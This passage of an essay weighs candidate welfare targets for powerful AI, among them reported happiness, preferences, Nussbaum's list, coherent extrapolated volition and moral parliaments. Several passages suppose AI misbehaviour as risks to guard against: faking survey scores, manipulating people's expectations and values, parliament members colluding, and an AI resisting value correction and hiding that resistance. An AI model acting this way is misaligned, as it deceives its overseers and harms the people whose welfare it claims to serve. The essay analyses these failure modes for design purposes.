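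The support for these claims is mostly theoretical. Höffken reviews evolutionary explanations, not the experiments behind them, and acknowledges that the list of needs isn't very surprising. An AI should treat the claims as hypotheses to check with the person concerned. If a man spends four hours a night on social media, the AI could suggest a week off and ask how he feels afterwards.

Evolutionary theory supports more definite conclusions about bodies. Most mammals make vitamin C, but humans can't, because our distant ancestors lost the ability, probably while they were eating plenty of fruit. This explains why sailors on long voyages got scurvy when the ship's rats didn't. But the reason to give a sailor a lemon is that scurvy makes his gums bleed and can kill him. Doctors knew this long before anyone had an evolutionary explanation for scurvy.

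Höffken describes the same limit in psychology. Evolutionary research can show people what to do *if* they want to be happy, but it can't show whether happiness, or anything else, is worth pursuing. A welfare target has to specify what is worth pursuing, so evolutionary research alone can't supply one.

### Reported happiness

Fitness failed as a target because it ranked lives badly, putting a doctor who deceived his patients above a contented translator, and because a powerful optimizer could raise it while making people miserable. Reported happiness ranks ordinary lives much better, since the translator would rate her life highly, but it does badly as a target for a powerful optimizer.

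One problem with making total happiness the target is hedonic adaptation. Suppose a woman's feelings depend only on how much her income has changed since the previous year. Over her life, those yearly changes add up to her last income minus her first. If her income rises from $20,000 to $60,000, the total is $40,000 whether the rise comes when she is 30 or 80. An AI that maximised her total happiness would therefore have no reason to spare her fifty years of poverty. Real people don't adapt so completely, but the more they do, the less reason such an AI has to improve their lives early.

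Lowering people's expectations could also be easier than improving anything. For example, convincing a man that everyone's flat is damp could raise his rating as much as fixing the damp in his own.

Altering people's brains could work even better. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains, and some of the rats pressed a lever hundreds of times an hour to get the stimulation. Some neuroscientists now think that this kind of stimulation makes animals want more of it without giving them much pleasure. If so, an AI that did this to people might not improve their welfare even by a hedonist's standards. The AI could also raise the survey scores by editing the file, for example by changing fours to nines.

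People can also report contentment in bad conditions without interference from an AI. Philosophers call this adaptive preferences, meaning preferences that have adjusted downward to match what a person can get. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting hardship often learn to take pleasure in small mercies. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, and there was little reason to think the widows were healthier.

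The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They showed no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see that their situation could be different. An AI that maximised reported satisfaction might have cancelled the programme because it made the women less satisfied with their lives.

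Outsiders can easily abuse this argument to dismiss any contentment they don't understand. The villagers whom Galbraith and colleagues interviewed were satisfied with very little money, and they may have been right to be. One test is whether people would take something better if they could have it without losing what they value. Hardly anyone turns down clean water, but many people would turn down a higher income that meant moving away from their family.

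### Preferences

An AI could instead try to give people what they want. Dale and Saad point out that social scientists know how to measure preferences, economists have formal tools for representing them, and machine learning can extract them from data. But they warn that being easier to work with doesn't make a target right.

Preferences often rest on mistakes. Someone with a cold may want antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus. An AI scored on the share of a person's preferences that are satisfied can also raise its score by changing the preferences. If a man has six of the ten things he wants, the AI's score is 60%. It could reach 100% by getting him the other four or by persuading him to stop wanting them, and persuasion may well be easier if one of the four is a reconciliation with his daughter.

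Counting only informed preferences solves the antibiotics problem, but the AI then acts on its own prediction of what the man would say if he were better informed. He can't confirm that prediction, so when the AI overrules him, he can't easily tell whether it is right.

Designers also have to decide whose preferences count. Dale and Saad see nothing necessarily wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its owner's wishes if it can affect hardly anyone else. That doesn't carry over to a system that could shape humanity's whole future, partly because some people are sadists. Even if getting what he wants is good for a sadist, that isn't a reason to give it to him, so a target for everyone's welfare also needs some rule about fairness.

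### Lists of goods

An objective list that includes literacy and health is harder to cheat than a satisfaction score, because persuading people to expect less can raise their satisfaction but can't teach them to read or cure their malaria. The list also protects people who have come to hope for less.

Nussbaum's list, among the best known, has ten items, including life, bodily health, the ability to think and imagine, friendship, play and some control over one's surroundings. She lists what people should be *able* to do, without requiring them to do it. A monk who fasts and a farmer who is starving may eat the same amount, but only the monk could choose to eat more. An AI that targeted the amount people ate might force-feed the monk.

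Someone still has to choose the list. Nussbaum revised hers after discussions with people in several countries, including poor women in India, and she thinks people with different religions and philosophies could accept it. One item is being able to live with concern for animals and plants, which many people would leave off. Sen, who shares much of her approach, objects to theorists fixing a single list without public discussion.

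An AI given a list also needs a way to weigh the items against each other when they conflict, as play and health do for a keen rock climber. And developers would have to turn "friendship" into something a computer can measure, such as the number of people someone talks to each week. A capable AI could then raise that number without anyone gaining a friend.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 so that programmers wouldn't have to write down a theory of the good. In his simplest illustration, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that knows this should give him box B, since he wants the diamond.

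The full procedure takes this much further:

1. The AI builds a model of each person, including what they want and how they make decisions.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. It also makes them more like the people they wish they were, so a smoker who hates her craving would no longer have it.
3. It lets these improved people grow up further together, because people develop their values partly by arguing with one another and living together.
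4. It compares the results and acts only where people's wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to take less agreement to stop the AI than to start it.

He meant this as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could later replace. It would probably protect the translator, because nothing suggests that learning more biology would make her want descendants.

Nobody has shown that the procedure would give a definite answer. A person might end up with different values depending on whether they read Bentham or Aristotle first. Step 3 requires the AI to predict how a whole culture would develop, and small differences at the start can grow into large ones, as they do in the weather. Even if each person's wishes became stable, different people's wishes might not agree. The AI would then do very little, which is safe but disappointing. It might still find near-universal agreement on a few things,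 such as avoiding extinction.

A powerful AI can also change the human values it is supposed to learn. An agent with a fixed goal usually has reason to protect that goal, but if the goal is to give people whatever they want, it stays the same when people start to want something else. Protecting its goal therefore gives the AI no reason to leave people's values alone. It may even do better by its own standard if people come to want simple things that it can easily supply.

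Designers could tell the AI to use the values people had before it existed. But someone from 1926 would have had no considered opinion about IVF or the internet, and values from 2026 may be just as unhelpful about later technologies. Averaging people's values over several decades would only slow the target's drift. The AI can't avoid all influence either, because a good answer to a question changes what people think. A rule against obviously damaging methods, such as lying, terrifying people and getting them addicted, would be much easier to write, but it would leave the AI a lot of room to steer people's values.

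### A parliament of theories

Every theory of welfare has problems, so a designer might give several theories some influence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop an idea that Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. In their imagined parliament, each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and then vote.

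Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliamentary approach with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also care about vertebrates such as pigs, 10 care about all animals including clams, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. So 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie and 10 strongly oppose the clams. None strongly opposes the curry, and they expect it to win, although few delegates would have picked it first.

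Their voting rule encourages such compromises. The delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote, so even a tiny group is worth winning over. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice this, but the delegates can't because they are imaginary.

Suppose an AI uses this method to advise a health service, and the fitness view holds 5 of the 100 seats. To keep things simple, assume that the other theories agree with one another. Each side scores the options from 0 to 10 on its own scale:

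| Option | Other theories (95 seats) | Fitness view (5 seats) |
|---|---|---|
| Pain clinics | 10 | 0 |
| A ban on contraception | 0 | 10 |
| Pain clinics and some fertility treatment | 9.6 | 2 |

Without a deal, the clinics would have a 95% chance of winning and the ban a 5% chance. The expected value is then 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 for the other theories and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the fitness view. Both sides do better with the third option, so both should vote for it. That option includes some fertility treatment, which the fitness view favors and many patients want anyway, and it keeps contraception legal.

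The alternative is to choose the option with the highest expected score, as Mogensen and MacAskill do, but then an unlikely theory can decide the outcome if the values it assigns are large enough. If the fitness view valued the ban at 1,000 because of all the future descendants, the ban would score 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and the clinics would score only 9.5. In the parliament, the fitness view would still have five seats, so even if its delegates held out for the ban, they would lose the vote 95 to 5.

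The parliament has a serious theoretical defect, which Newberry and Ord acknowledge. With three equally likely theories, it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it makes decisions one at a time, it may make a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory. Making every decision in advance could avoid this, but nobody can do that. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* also finds that unlikely theories are less likely to dominate under bargaining, but tentatively concludes that adding up the scores is better overall.

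When an AI is dividing up money, it could do so without deciding which theory of welfare is correct. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss splitting charitable donations according to the probability of the theories that recommend each charity. If the AI gave the fitness view a probability of 5%, it would allocate £50,000 of a £1 million budget according to that view. This doesn't work for decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to ban something.

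Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs that acts only with wide agreement and doesn't weight seats by probability. They suggest testing it with three copies of GPT-4, trained to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a believer in common-sense morality. Researchers would show them invented evidence that evolution alone explains why people think early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional. The parliament passes if at least one of them votes no.

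If each member had a 10% chance of falling for a bad argument, and their mistakes were independent, all three would fall for it only 0.1% of the time. But copies of the same model learned from the same data, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Dale and Saad would vary the members' training data and designs. They also consider having members vote without debating first, to prevent groupthink and collusion, and giving humans a veto.

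A strict voting rule also gives minorities a lot of power. If the parliament had 20 members and needed all of them to agree, a single member that equated welfare with fitness could block any treatment that reduced fertility. If it needed only 18 votes, that member could not block the treatment alone. Dale and Saad accept that a parliament that does nothing when its members disagree is unsuitable where delay is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway.

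### What developers write about users' welfare

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' wellbeing alongside their immediate requests, deeper goals, unstated standards and right to make their own decisions, and to give weight to their "long-term flourishing". For example, if a user mentions that they'll lose their job unless they fix some code, Claude might consider whether to address the stress as well as the code.

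Askell and colleagues don't define wellbeing in this guidance or appeal to biology. They come closest to a criterion when they discuss reliance on Claude, which they consider acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. This resembles an informed-preference theory. Someone who just wants working code may be happy never to learn to write it. Someone who has said they want to improve would probably want to be taught.

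They also ask Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about how to be good for someone. They note that people often regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of care. This treats culture as evidence about what is good for people, without assuming that an idea is good for them because it has spread.

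OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. It organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Welfare isn't one of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, though the last two, human agency and care, come close. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes paying attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. The explanations Newsroom America reports don't define welfare or refer to biology.

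These documents describe the companies' aims, and their models may behave differently, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge about Claude. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version and that it is exploring new ways to train them.

A company may reasonably leave welfare undefined while its models mostly answer questions and write code, because users can ignore bad advice. Leaving it undefined would be riskier for a system that could change people's lives without asking them.

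### What a designer can do

A designer who can't find a perfect target can still make the worst failures less likely.

An AI could use several measures of welfare, such as mood, life satisfaction, meaning, health and what people say they would choose again, because a single measure can miss an improvement. For example, the families in the prefabricated houses in Latin America had a lasting gain in satisfaction with their housing that did not show in their overall ratings.

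Using several measures means deciding how to combine them. If the AI adds up the scores, it can raise someone's mood from 6 to 10, let their sense of meaning fall from 7 to 4, and count this as an improvement. If it can't let any score fall, it will advise people against having a baby, since the first months are often exhausting. Using several measures also doesn't prevent tampering, because an AI that can edit one survey answer can edit them all.

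An AI could also track lasting circumstances, such as whether people have work, a decent home, friends and the freedom to leave. These matter even after people have stopped noticing them, and they are harder to fake than a mood. But the designers' own ideas about a good life will influence which circumstances the AI tracks. Many people born deaf, for example, don't regard deafness as a misfortune and wouldn't want an AI to keep trying to fix it.

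The designer should not let the AI improve its score by altering people. One way to enforce this is to judge each change by the standards people had before it as well as those they have afterwards. The man with the damp flat might feel fine once he expected less, but by his old standards nothing would have improved, so the AI would get no credit.

This rule would also block some good changes. An alcoholic may not want to be sober until he has been sober for a year. People with depression often want a treatment that changes how they feel, so the rule needs an exception for changes that people ask for. But a persuasive AI could then talk people into asking for a change.

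Finally, people need to be able to correct the target, because they will discover mistakes in it. Anthropic currently asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical principles, reasoning that imperfect training could give a model bad values without anyone noticing. OpenAI's revised Model Spec adds a principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

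Correcting the target takes time, and a slower AI will sometimes help people later than it could have. Anyone who can correct the target can also make it worse or change it to serve their own interests. The people a bad target harms most may not complain, as the widows near Calcutta didn't, so overseers would have to look for problems themselves.

An AI may also resist attempts to change its values. Dale and Saad point out that an agent with almost any set of values has a reason to resist, because it will achieve less by those values if they are changed. Developers can penalise resistance during training, but only when they detect it, so they may teach the AI to hide it.
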